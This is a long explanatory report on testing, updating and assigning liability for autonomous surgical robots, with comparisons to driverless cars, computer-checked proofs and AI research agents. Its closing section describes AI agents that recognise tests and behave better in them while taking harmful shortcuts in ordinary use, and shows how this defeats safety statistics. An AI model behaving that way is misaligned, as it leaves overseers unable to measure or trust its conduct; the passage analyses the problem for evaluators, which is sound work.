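Pooling data also protects patients. If 20 hospitals each needed 680 operations to discover the same software fault, about 270 patients would suffer serious errors, compared with 14 if the hospitals shared their data. Separate tests would also produce more false alarms. If there were no real change in performance, the chance of a false alarm in at least one of the 20 hospitals would be 64 percent.

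However, pooled data can hide a local problem. If the rate doubles at only one of the 20 hospitals, perhaps because of a badly calibrated camera, the overall rate rises to only 1.05 percent and the pooled test will usually miss the change. The registry should therefore also test each hospital's data separately, and investigate any alarm before attributing it to the robot. Its estimates of detection time must also include the time an outcome takes to appear, since a leak that doctors diagnose three weeks after surgery can't raise an alarm before then.

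The figure of 680 operations also applies only if the rate was already 2 percent when the test began. If the rate doubles later, the score may already be well below zero and will take longer to reach the threshold. A variant called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps the score from dropping below zero, but it gives more false alarms for the same threshold. Surgeons already use such methods. Alemzadeh and colleagues cite a 2013 analysis by Holzhey and colleagues that applied one to 3,895 heart valve operations at a single centre.

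### Software updates and change control plans

A software update can cause the kind of rise these tests are designed to detect. The *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report*, from the British regulator MHRA, notes that the behaviour of many AI systems is hard to trace or fully anticipate.

In the United States, a manufacturer can get some updates authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), asks for three things:

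- a description of the planned changes
- the method for developing, validating and introducing them, which includes the FDA's headings of data management, retraining and performance evaluation
- an assessment of the effects of the changes.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. After that, the manufacturer can release the listed changes without a new application for each. The guidance is formally a set of recommendations and also covers labelling and quality control (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). IMDRF (2026), an international forum of regulators, describes the same three parts and adds that the manufacturer must set the acceptance criteria beforehand and keep the device within its original intended use.

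Every retrained model needs new testing, and how much depends on what changed. If engineers retrain the clipping robot on more videos of ordinary gallbladders, and it still does the same job with the same cameras, the tests in the plan may be enough. A robot that will now operate on badly inflamed gallbladders, or choose a target that the surgeon used to mark, needs new evidence from patients. It would probably also need a new FDA review, because the original authorisation did not cover the new use.

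The weakness of these plans is that regulators approve the method before anyone has seen the result. If the only criterion is overall accuracy, a network could pass by improving on easy cases while getting worse at recognising crossed arteries. Each plan should set a minimum accuracy for each difficult group of cases and state how many cases from each group the test must include.

### Releasing an update in stages

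Suppose the clipping robot runs version 4, and its developers have retrained the network to make version 5. They could release it as follows.

1. *Replay.* The developers run both versions on 3,000 recorded operations that neither network saw in training. Version 4 picks the wrong target in 12 and version 5 in six. This looks like a clear improvement, but four of the six are cases that version 4 got right, so the update corrected ten errors and introduced four. A split at least this uneven would occur about 18 percent of the time if the versions were equally good. The developers should find out what the four new errors have in common before going on.
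2. *Shadow running.* Version 4 controls the robot in 500 live operations while version 5 runs silently. Surgeons review every case in which the two disagree. This stage can reveal trouble with new cameras or slow computers that old recordings would not show. It can't test version 5's own movements, so the developers also need to try the update on organs on the bench.
3. *Limited release.* Three hospitals use version 5, and the surgeon approves each clip. The sequential test starts again from zero. After 290 operations in a row without a serious error, it would conclude that the rate is still 1 percent, and more hospitals could switch. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 operations has only about a one in four chance of appearing by then, so monitoring has to continue.
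4. *Rollback.* Version 4 stays available, and the developers decide in advance what will bring it back, such as one clip on the wrong duct or an alarm from the sequential test. They should rehearse the switch, because an old version may not work with new settings or instruments. No robot should change version during an operation.

Rollback does not help patients who have already had surgery with the faulty version, so the hospital has to find them through its records and check them for harm. The older version is not always safer, because going back to it restores any fault the update had fixed.

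### AI that reviews surgical video

People can't watch every recording, so developers are building software to do it. Video can reveal a lot that reports leave out. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* cites audits in which surgeons correctly reached the critical view of safety in only 9 to 16 percent of gallbladder removals, although guidelines recommend it for all of them. Software can already judge that view almost as accurately as experts. Adverse events are harder to detect because they are rare, look different each time and often have no clear beginning.

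Suppose a program reviews recordings of 1,000 operations, 20 of which include an adverse event. If it catches 90 percent of the events and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other operations, it flags 67 operations, 18 of them correctly. Most of the flags are false, but surgeons need to watch only 67 recordings instead of 1,000.

It is hard to confirm that the program catches 90 percent. A reviewer that was trained on the same videos as the robot or uses the same camera may make the same mistakes, as may a monitor that acts during surgery. The recording is also incomplete evidence. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* cautions against taking the comparison with flight recorders too far, because tissue bends and varies between patients, which makes it much harder to measure than the state of an aircraft.

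People therefore have to check a random sample of the operations that the program did not flag. If surgeons watch 200 of these 933 operations and find no adverse events, the upper limit on the share with an adverse event is about 1.5 percent. The program could still have missed up to 14 events, almost as many as the 18 it found. Patient outcomes provide another check. If a patient returns with a bile leak after an operation that was not flagged, the program may have missed an adverse event.

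The reviewing software will also receive updates. If a new version is better at spotting bleeding, the recorded rate of bleeding will rise even though the robot has not changed. New reporting practices probably inflated the MAUDE figures in 2012 in a similar way. Before comparing rates, the registry can run the new version on a year of old recordings, so that both rates come from the same version.

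## Settling who is liable for harm

The recordings that help developers find a fault are also the main evidence for an injured patient seeking compensation. If a surgeon steered the robot, the patient knows whose movement caused the injury, but after an autonomous operation it may turn out that nobody in the room did anything wrong.

Suppose a robot is removing a gallbladder, and the surgeon has correctly marked the cystic duct for it to cut. The manufacturer states in the manual that the scissors stop within 2 mm of the planned point. The scissors travel 1.8 mm too far, within that tolerance, and cut into the main bile duct, which in this patient lies half a millimetre behind the cystic duct. Tissue hides the main duct from the camera. The blades close in 0.3 seconds, and the surgeon would need about 0.7 seconds to react. The patient needs major surgery to repair the duct. The robot's depth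 measurements come from software that another company supplied.

The patient could sue up to four parties, and each claim would need different evidence.

| Defendant | What the patient would try to show | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | A careless decision before or after the cut | Scans, consent form, dismissed alarms, time taken to recognise the injury |
| Hospital | Poor training, credentialing or maintenance | Training files, service records, warnings the hospital received |
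| Manufacturer | An unsafe design, a faulty unit or inadequate warnings | Test results, reports of similar injuries, the manual |
| Software supplier | A defect in the software that led to the cut | Version history, depth estimates compared with the recording |

### What the surgeon could have done differently

Claims against surgeons usually rest on negligence, so the patient has to show that the surgeon failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Nobody could have stopped the blades in time, so failing to stop them was not careless. The patient's lawyer would look instead at decisions the surgeon had time to make. Perhaps a scan showed that the ducts lay unusually close together, or the surgeon skipped an X-ray that would have shown this. A surgeon who missed the bile leak for two days could also be liable for the harm the delay caused.

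In *Medical liability in paediatric robotic surgery*, Esposito, Gargiulo and colleagues (2026) argue that surgeons cannot delegate their professional liability to an automated system. They expect surgeons to understand the robot's limits and to be able to switch to keyhole or open surgery when it fails. It is reasonable that a surgeon can't excuse a poor decision by blaming the machine, but it would be unfair to hold a surgeon liable for a cut that no surgeon could have prevented. Esposito and colleagues also conclude that surgeon, hospital and manufacturer should share responsibility for complications.

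### The hospital and the duty to warn it

The best-known American ruling on warnings about surgical robots concerns a da Vinci operation in 2008. A urologist removed Fred Taylor's prostate while operating with the robot for the first time without an experienced colleague supervising. Intuitive Surgical, the manufacturer, had advised surgeons to choose patients with a body mass index below 30 and no earlier surgery on the lower abdomen. Taylor's index was 39, and he had had three such surgeries. The company also advised tilting patients steeply head-down, which the surgeon didn't do. Taylor's rectum was torn during the operation, and he never fully recovered. He died about four years later.

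The surgeon and the hospital settled. At trial, the jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning the surgeon. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court threw out that verdict and ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital.

Intuitive had relied on the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a manufacturer meets its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. The court replied that the doctrine did not cover warnings to the hospital, because the doctor is an intermediary only between the manufacturer and the patient. The hospital owned the robot and decided who could use it, so it needed to know the risks. It had let the urologist operate alone after two supervised operations, while two other hospitals in the state required three or four. Experts testified that surgeons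 become confident with the robot only after 150 to 250 operations.

Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers' Duty to Warn*, calls the ruling an unwarranted expansion of the duty. The state's hospital association also sided with Intuitive, arguing that hospitals are not in the best position to decide which procedure a patient should have. That may be true, but hospitals decide who is qualified to perform it. The court's reasoning is even more persuasive for an autonomous robot, because the hospital also chooses the software version and arranges for a second surgeon nearby. A useful warning to the hospital would list the errors that a supervisor cannot stop.

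The court made two other rulings that matter for the bile duct case. It held that strict liability applies to inadequate warnings about such devices, so the patient doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. But it approved letting the jury consider whether the surgeon's negligence was a superseding cause, an independent event that relieves the manufacturer of liability. A manufacturer therefore has a strong reason to blame the surgeon. At Taylor's trial, an expert who testified about Intuitive's training told the jury that the surgeon had been negligent.

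In the bile duct case, that defence would be weak. If the manufacturer had tested supervisors with planted errors and found that none stopped a cut like this one, the patient's lawyer could show the jury the results. If the manufacturer had never run such a test, the lawyer could ask why it relied on the surgeon as a safeguard.

A claim about maintenance requires careful records from the day of the operation. Esposito and colleagues reviewed their 205 robotic operations on children and found seven technical incidents. The robot responded late to the joystick in three, a pedal malfunctioned in two, and someone accidentally disconnected a power cable in two. None of the children suffered complications. All of these robots were teleoperated, but responsibility for such incidents can still be unclear. A delayed response may be the manufacturer's fault, while a disconnected cable is more likely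 to be the hospital's. In a national survey, 11 of 14 Italian centres shared the children's robot with adult departments, so the team using a robot may not be the one that maintains it.

### How the approval route limits American lawsuits

In the United States, injured patients mostly sue under state law. The Medical Device Amendments, a 1976 federal law, prevent states from imposing device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. If a state court's decision that a design was unsafe counts as such a requirement, federal law blocks, or preempts, the claim. Whether preemption applies depends largely on how the device reached the market.

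In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a patient's claim over the design of a device with 510(k) clearance because 510(k) review is "focused on equivalence, not safety". Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery in 1990 when her pacemaker failed, and her doctor thought the likely cause was a defective lead, the part that carries the signal to the heart. The FDA had cleared the lead in 1982 as substantially equivalent to older ones, and had told Medtronic that this was not an endorsement of its safety. A 510(k) review took an average of 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval.

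Premarket approval led to the opposite result in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008). A balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery during a procedure in 1996. The artery was heavily calcified, and his doctor had used the catheter against the advice on its label and inflated it to 10 atmospheres, above its limit of 8. The court held that federal law barred the Riegels' claims because the FDA had reviewed this catheter's own design and label, and Medtronic could not make changes affecting safety without permission. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.*, the 8-to-1 decision covers claims of strict liability and of negligence in design, testing, manufacturing and labelling, where those claims would add to the federal requirements.

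Justice Scalia, writing for the court, argued that a jury sees the patient a design injured but not the patients it helped. This argument is serious in the case of an autonomous robot that injures fewer people than surgeons do, because the patients it spares never find out that they would have been injured. Justice Ginsburg replied in dissent that even careful regulators miss dangers, and that Congress had created no federal compensation to replace the lawsuits. She found it hard to believe that a law passed to protect patients was meant to take away their main remedy.

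Both rulings allow "parallel" claims, in which the patient alleges that the manufacturer broke a federal rule and that state law provides damages for the same conduct. A patient could bring one if the manufacturer changed an approved robot's software without the required permission or delivered a unit that did not meet its approved tolerance.

The bile duct patient's claim therefore depends on which regulatory route was chosen for the robot years before the operation. If the robot had 510(k) clearance, as most surgical robots do, the patient could argue that a 2 mm tolerance is unsafe so close to the main duct. If it had premarket approval, which requires the strongest evidence of safety, that argument would probably fail. A parallel claim would probably fail too, because the robot performed as approved. If the surgeon and hospital were also careful, the patient might have no successful claim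 against anyone.

It is less clear whether De Novo classification preempts a patient's claim. Its special controls are more specific than the general rules in Lohr's case, but they may not set a requirement for the disputed feature. For example, AquaBeam's controls require its manufacturer to measure targeting accuracy, which is different from the FDA approving a particular tolerance. A court would have to compare the patient's claim with the exact wording of each control.

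### Telling patients about unknown risks

A patient can also claim that a doctor failed to explain the risks properly. Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, considered such a claim about ROBODOC, the bone-milling robot, in *VI ZR 323/04* (2006).

In September 1995, a surgeon used ROBODOC to fit a woman's hip implant in a five-and-a-half-hour operation. The implant was correctly positioned, but the operation damaged her sciatic nerve, and she had lasting problems with her leg and foot. An expert told the lower court that operating in the narrow space around the hip socket can overstretch the nerve and that surgeons cannot always avoid this. The judges found no error in the treatment.

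The Bundesgerichtshof accepted that medicine needs new methods to progress. Doctors may use one if they have responsibly compared its expected benefits and its known and suspected disadvantages with standard treatment. They must also tell the patient clearly that the method may carry risks nobody yet knows about. The patient needs this warning to choose between the familiar dangers of standard treatment and the unfamiliar dangers of a new one, though with an established treatment it would only cause needless worry. The woman's doctors had told her that the method was new but had not warned her that it might carry unknown risks.

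The patient still lost her case. Her doctors had warned her about nerve damage, the harm she suffered, although they were describing the conventional operation. The court reasoned that she had accepted that risk, so it did not matter that she hadn't been told about other risks that never materialised.

This makes the ruling less useful to the bile duct patient. Surgeons routinely warn that gallbladder removal can injure the bile duct. If this patient's surgeon gave that warning, a German court would probably reject a claim based only on the missing warning about unknown risks, even though the robot caused the injury in an unfamiliar way. The patient would have a better argument if the developers already had evidence that the robot cuts too deep. The court said doctors need not pass on mere speculation about a new method but may have to mention suspicions once they become substantial enough.

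CE certification, the European safety mark, shows only that a device may be sold, according to *Haftung bei Neulandmethode* (2022), a German legal article on liability for new methods. Certification does not make a new operation standard treatment, so a hospital can't assume that the special duty to inform patients ends when the robot goes on sale.

### The new European rules on defective products

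The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), gives patients a stronger claim against manufacturers. It covers products first supplied or used commercially in the EU from December 9, 2026. Robots in use before then stay under the older rules, although a patient might argue that software supplied later is a new product.

The manufacturer of a defective product is liable even if it took reasonable care. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In the bile duct case, the product could stay within its stated tolerance and still be defective, because the company chose the tolerance. If scans showed that the two ducts often lie less than 2 mm apart, the patient could argue that the design was unsafe for ordinary anatomy. The company can escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge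 available while it controlled the product was not enough for anyone to discover the defect. That would be hard to prove if measuring old scans for a day would have revealed the problem.

Software counts as a product, so the supplier of the depth software could be liable too. Suppose the recording shows that the software's depth estimate was off by 1.6 mm and the scissors by only 0.2 mm. If the court finds that the software was defective and made the robot defective, the patient can claim the full amount from either company. The robot's manufacturer can't make the patient claim from the supplier instead, but it can usually try to recover the money from the supplier itself. It can give up this right by contract if the supplier is a small enterprise.

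Manufacturers also remain responsible for updates under their control, and for failing to provide updates needed for safety. A hospital could take on a manufacturer's liability if it substantially modified the robot without the manufacturer's involvement and put it back into service. Retraining the depth software on the hospital's own videos might count as a substantial modification if it created a new danger not foreseen in the original risk assessment.

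#### Evidence and presumptions

Patients normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. When a robot uses a neural network, the manufacturer holds most of the evidence. Under the directive, a patient who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose whatever evidence is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in a form people can understand, which could matter a great deal because a patient can do little with gigabytes of raw sensor readings.

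A court must presume that the product was defective if

- the company fails to disclose the relevant evidence
- the patient shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of harm
- the patient shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

The bile duct patient may not be able to use the last of these, since the robot did what its manual described. But the court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or the link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with recordings showing that the cut went wrong because someone bumped the table.

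The directive also treats the surgeon's role very differently from the Washington ruling. If a defect and a surgeon's mistake together cause an injury, the manufacturer still owes the patient full compensation. National law may let the manufacturer recover a share from the surgeon or hospital, but the patient does not have to wait while they settle that.

#### National laws and the abandoned AI directive

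Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in June that only about a third had published draft bills. Faegre Drinker (2026) found that many were making no progress and that national differences were already appearing, although the directive allows very few. The German government adopted a draft in December 2025 that follows the directive closely, according to the *PLD implementation tracker*. Patients generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has adopted it, so lawyers need to check the law where the injury happened.

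The directive covers claims about products but leaves negligence claims against surgeons and hospitals to national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove when AI was involved, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European patient may therefore find it easier to prove a claim against the robot's manufacturer than one against the hospital that failed to maintain it.

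### Who should bear the loss

Some doctors want a person to remain answerable for whatever a robot does. In *Humanoid robots in the operating room*, Kernbach, Brat and colleagues (2026) favour supervised autonomy, in which identifiable people keep the final clinical responsibility. They think this is the most practical model for now, and that full autonomy would leave gaps in liability that current rules can't fill. Under supervised autonomy, the patient also knows whom to ask for an explanation, and the surgeon has a reason to turn down unsuitable cases.

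In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish warned that this arrangement can leave the human operator of an automated system to absorb the blame, protecting the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots then mishandled the aircraft. Elish objected that the focus on their errors drew attention away from the automation, which had left them with little practice for such a moment.

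One reply is that surgeons have more control than this comparison suggests. They choose the patient and decide whether to use the robot at all. Taylor's surgeon went ahead despite three warnings from the manufacturer, so it would be strange to call him a bystander. Another reply is that negligence law already protects operators who had no chance to act. But a surgeon may spend years defending a lawsuit before a court agrees that he or she could not have stopped the cut, and colleagues or newspapers may assign blame before then.

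Elish's argument is convincing in the bile duct case but much less so in Taylor's. Holding the surgeon liable for the 0.3-second cut would not make the next cut safer, because the surgeon's only alternative is to refuse to use the robot. The manufacturer can tighten the tolerance, exclude patients whose ducts lie too close together or add a sensor. It can also spread the cost over every robot it sells. Once tests show that supervisors can't stop a particular error, the manufacturer should normally bear the resulting loss, while surgeons and hospitals remain liable for their own decisions.

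Manufacturers could object that they would then pay even when their robot is safer than a surgeon. The cost might still be manageable. Suppose a robot seriously injures 0.15 percent of patients, half the rate for surgeons, and each injury costs $600,000 to compensate. The cost averages $900 per operation, which the manufacturer can include in the price. A small company would need insurance, because a few early injuries could otherwise bankrupt it.

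#### Compensation without fault

A no-fault scheme would pay the patient without anyone having to prove negligence or a defect. New Zealand has one for injuries caused by medical treatment, although it excludes the ordinary consequences of a treatment. Esposito and colleagues note that the European Parliament proposed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund in 2017, because it can be hard to identify one responsible party when robots are highly autonomous. The Product Liability Directive also lets countries use compensation schemes when a defective product has injured someone and no liable company can pay, but this would not help a patient injured by a robot that was not defective.

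A no-fault scheme would help the bile duct patient most in the United States if the robot had premarket approval. The patient would still have to prove that the operation caused the injury, but would not have to prove which of the scissors, the depth software or the surgeon was to blame. The scheme could later recover money from anyone who had been careless.

The main objection is that manufacturers would have less reason to prevent injuries if every company paid the same amount into the fund. Charging each one according to its robot's injury rate would solve part of this. In the example above, the manufacturer of a robot with an injury rate of 0.3 percent would pay $1,800 per operation instead of $900. But the charges would have to be based on several years of data. At a true rate of 0.15 percent, 10,000 operations would cause 15 injuries on average, but the count could easily fall anywhere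 from 8 to 23 by chance.

A fund could also hide faults that a lawsuit would expose, because nobody would need to examine the manufacturer's test results before paying. Any scheme for surgical robots should therefore send each case to an independent investigator with access to the full recording, even when nobody disputes the payment.

### When refusing a better robot becomes negligent

If autonomous robots become clearly safer than surgeons, a patient injured in a conventional operation might sue the surgeon for not using one. Courts usually judge doctors by what other competent doctors do, so surgeons who decline to use a robot while it is still new face little legal risk.

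Following common practice is not always a defence, however. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the judges thought the whole industry might have been too slow to adopt them. The Washington Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Helling v. Carey* (1974), when it found eye doctors negligent for not testing a young woman for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test people under 40. The test was cheap and harmless, whereas surgical robots are expensive and can injure patients. Few courts elsewhere have followed the decision.

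Surgeons would probably have a duty to mention the robot before they had a duty to use it. In the ROBODOC case, Germany's Bundesgerichtshof confirmed that choosing the method is mainly the doctor's job, but doctors must tell patients about the alternatives when several equally suitable treatments carry different risks or chances of success. Once good trials show that an autonomous robot is at least as safe as conventional surgery for a particular group of patients, a German surgeon who offers only conventional surgery may have to mention the robot to patients in that group.

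The patient would also have to prove that the robot would have prevented the injury, typically by showing that this is more likely than not. Suppose surgeons injure 0.3 percent of patients and the robot 0.15 percent. If the robot injures only people whom a surgeon would also have injured, it would spare half of the patients whom surgeons injure. This patient's chance of being spared would then be 50 percent, just short of what an American court would normally require. The chance is higher if the robot tends to injure different people than surgeons do. Only a comparison in similar patients can establish the two rates, so the claim would depend on a kind of trial that few autonomous robots have had.

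Courts would also need to consider what the hospital could afford and whether its staff were trained to use the robot. A surgeon who uses an unfamiliar robot for fear of a lawsuit may be more dangerous than one who operates by hand. And if the law penalised surgeons for refusing the robot while holding them liable for robotic cuts they could not stop, they would face a lawsuit whichever they chose.

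## Applying these methods to other autonomous systems

People can't check the work of some other autonomous systems as it happens, either. How much of the preceding advice applies to one of these systems depends on whether anyone can measure if its results are right, how soon they can do so, how many comparable cases there are, and whether the system behaves the same way in tests as in use.

A scanner can measure a bone-milling robot's cut within minutes, but the patient's outcome may take years to appear, and a trial might include only a hundred or so operations. The robot mills the same way whether or not the operation is part of a trial. Other autonomous systems differ greatly on these points.

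### Driverless cars

Waymo, which runs taxis with nobody at the wheel in several American cities, has published its crash record for 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82 percent. The rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone was 95 percent lower.

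No surgical robot has a record of this size. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had reported 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025. The fleet therefore added about 100 million miles in six months, or roughly 550,000 a day. Under the rule that requires about 1,000 injury-free gallbladder operations, the cars would need 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show that they beat the human rate, a distance the fleet covers in about a day and a half.

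With this much data, analysts can also break down the average by city and type of crash, which they could not do as finely with a trial of 115 knees. Injury crashes fell by 90 percent in San Francisco but by 65 percent in Los Angeles. Collisions between vehicles at intersections fell by 96 percent, while rear-end collisions fell by only 48 percent. *Rise of the machines* (2026), an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 percent less often. So other people's mistakes probably caused most of the remaining rear-end crashes.

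The human benchmark needs more care than the count of Waymo's crashes. Companies have to report even minor contact involving a driverless car, whereas people often don't report their crashes to the police. Waymo allows for this by assuming that 32 percent of human injury crashes go unreported. Without that assumption, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction 74 percent, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the adjustment. Teoh and colleagues instead read the descriptions of driverless crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported. They found 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes, but warned that reading every description by hand can't continue as fleets grow.

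Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raises another difficulty in Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so many of its recorded miles were driven by versions that no longer exist. The number of miles Waymo drives partly solves this problem too. If the whole fleet switched to a new version, it would drive over 16 million miles in a month. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 60 injury crashes and Waymo, at its current rate, about 11, so it would soon be clear if the new version had lost that advantage. Deaths are too rare to check this quickly. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, showing that a version did better would take 300 million miles without one, or about 18 months.

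It takes much less testing to detect a very bad system. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source driving software Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The software had 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Bench tests of surgical robots are useful because they can also reveal a very bad system early.

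### Why a good average did not keep Waymo on the freeway

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

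According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department's explanation was that the cars kept entering work zones with construction workers present, despite restrictions and corrective measures that followed similar incidents in May. The 82 percent figure does little to address this concern. Its human benchmark excludes freeways, so it can't be used to compare Waymo with human drivers there. It also counts only crashes, so it leaves out cases where a car drives past a road worker without hitting anyone.

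Even if the cars had hit people, the average would barely have changed. Suppose construction closures made up one mile in 10,000, or about 27,000 miles of the record, and injury crashes there happened at 100 times the ordinary human rate. That would add about ten crashes to the 180 or so in Waymo's record, and the overall reduction would be 81 percent instead of 82.

The three cars that entered the same closure presumably ran the same software, so their mistakes were not independent. For the same reason, a single wrong-duct clip should pause a surgical trial at every site. The May incidents strengthen the case, because a failure that returns after a repair suggests the company had not fully understood its cause.

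One objection is that some passengers will now travel by freeway with a human driver, who may be more dangerous. Finding out would require comparing Waymo with human drivers on freeways. The state still let Waymo carry passengers on city streets, where the evidence is good. Regulators could treat a surgical robot the same way, for example by barring it from operating on badly inflamed gallbladders but allowing other operations.

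### Computer-checked mathematics

When an AI system writes a proof that is too long or too strange for any mathematician to follow, people can still verify it with a proof assistant such as Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it.

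For example, to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author first defines a number *n* as even if there is a whole number *k* with *n* = *k* + *k*. If the two numbers are *a* + *a* and *b* + *b*, their sum can be rearranged as (*a* + *b*) + (*a* + *b*), which fits the definition. Lean requires the author to justify the rearrangement from the rules of addition, and its kernel checks every step this way, even in a proof with a million steps.

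People still have to check whether the theorem means what they think it means. Lean's conventions can surprise a newcomer. In its natural numbers, which have no negatives, 3 − 5 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. If an author forgets this, the theorem may be correctly proved but mean something quite different from what the author intended. But the statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, so an expert has a fair chance of reading them properly.

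Surgery has no equivalent of a proof checker, and better software alone would not provide one. Whether a proof is correct depends only on what is in the file, but whether a clip is in the right place depends on the patient's anatomy, which the robot can observe only through measurements that may be wrong. There is also no complete set of rules for determining whether a cut is right, because that depends partly on how the tissue heals.

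Failed attempts also do almost no harm in mathematics, whereas a surgical robot can't make many attempts on a patient and keep the best. If 99 of an AI's 100 proofs contain an error, the kernel rejects those 99 and the mathematician keeps the other one, so the AI's failure rate hardly matters and needs no confidence limits.

Proofs have a limited use in surgery. Lean could check the mathematics behind a control barrier function, but not whether the forbidden zone is in the right place.

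### AI that does research

Companies would like AI to do research on making AI safe, and some of that research has results anyone can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems develop training methods against ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, that public tests already measure. The best methods significantly reduced all ten. An assessor can check such work by rerunning the tests with new questions, much as they would measure a bone after a surgical robot has cut it.

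Choosing what to study is harder to assess. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two proposals for safety research is better. An AI model wrote the proposals. Four experienced researchers scored the proposals in each set from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The team kept only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence and in which the scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 comparisons.

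The best model agreed with the researchers' preferences in 60 percent of the comparisons, while another human expert would agree in an estimated 77 percent. With so few comparisons, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the best model might be not much better than guessing or close to the experts.

The experts' judgement is itself an unreliable standard. Before discussion, researchers agreed only 53 percent of the time. The team sensibly measured agreement between pairs who had not talked to each other, so the later improvement did not come just from people persuading their partners. But dropping the doubtful cases made the test easier than real work, where somebody has to decide about those too.

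The 77 percent agreement between the benchmark's labels and a second group of experts could mean that about 13 percent of the labels are wrong. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and the labels and the second group are equally accurate but make independent mistakes. They would agree 77 percent of the time if each were right about 87 percent of the time, since 0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77. A perfect judge would then score only about 87 percent, because it would lose points wherever a label was wrong. If the experts share a prejudice, their agreement is even weaker evidence that they are right.

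*IdeaTaste* (2026) instead had AI agents read a field's papers up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 research proposals, then compared the proposals with what the field published in 2026. The agents fell well short of the human researchers. Researchers don't always study what they should, so an unusual proposal might be ahead of its time. The study found some evidence against this, because in blinded reviews experts gave the lowest marks to ideas that no human paper shared. But the experts were again predicting success. Finding out whether a research direction was worth pursuing can take years, and by then the model that proposed it will be long out of date.

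### Agents that recognise a test

An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, such as writing and running code or searching files. Developers can run an agent thousands of times in a day, which should make it easier to validate than any surgical robot, provided that its behavior in the test cases is a fair sample of its behavior in use. All the statistics in this field rest on that assumption, which is safe for a robot that mills bone but may not hold for an agent.

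That assumption fails if the system can detect when it is being tested and behaves differently. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this without AI. Their software detected emissions tests from signs such as an unmoving steering wheel and turned the pollution controls up, so the cars passed in the laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road.

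An AI agent can learn to behave better in tests than in real use without anyone programming it to. A test may contain clues that it is a test, such as an invented company or an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave, and training may have rewarded good behaviour mainly in settings like that.

Suppose an agent takes a harmful shortcut in 5 percent of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 98 percent of tests, its developers will measure a rate of 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1 percent. Normally, 3,000 tests without a harmful shortcut would put the upper limit on the rate at 0.1 percent. Here, only the 60 tests the agent didn't recognise are evidence about ordinary tasks, and they support an upper limit of 5 percent. If the agent recognised every test, even a million clean tests would not support any limit. The developers don't know how many tests the agent recognises,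 and they can't find out by running more tests of the same kind.

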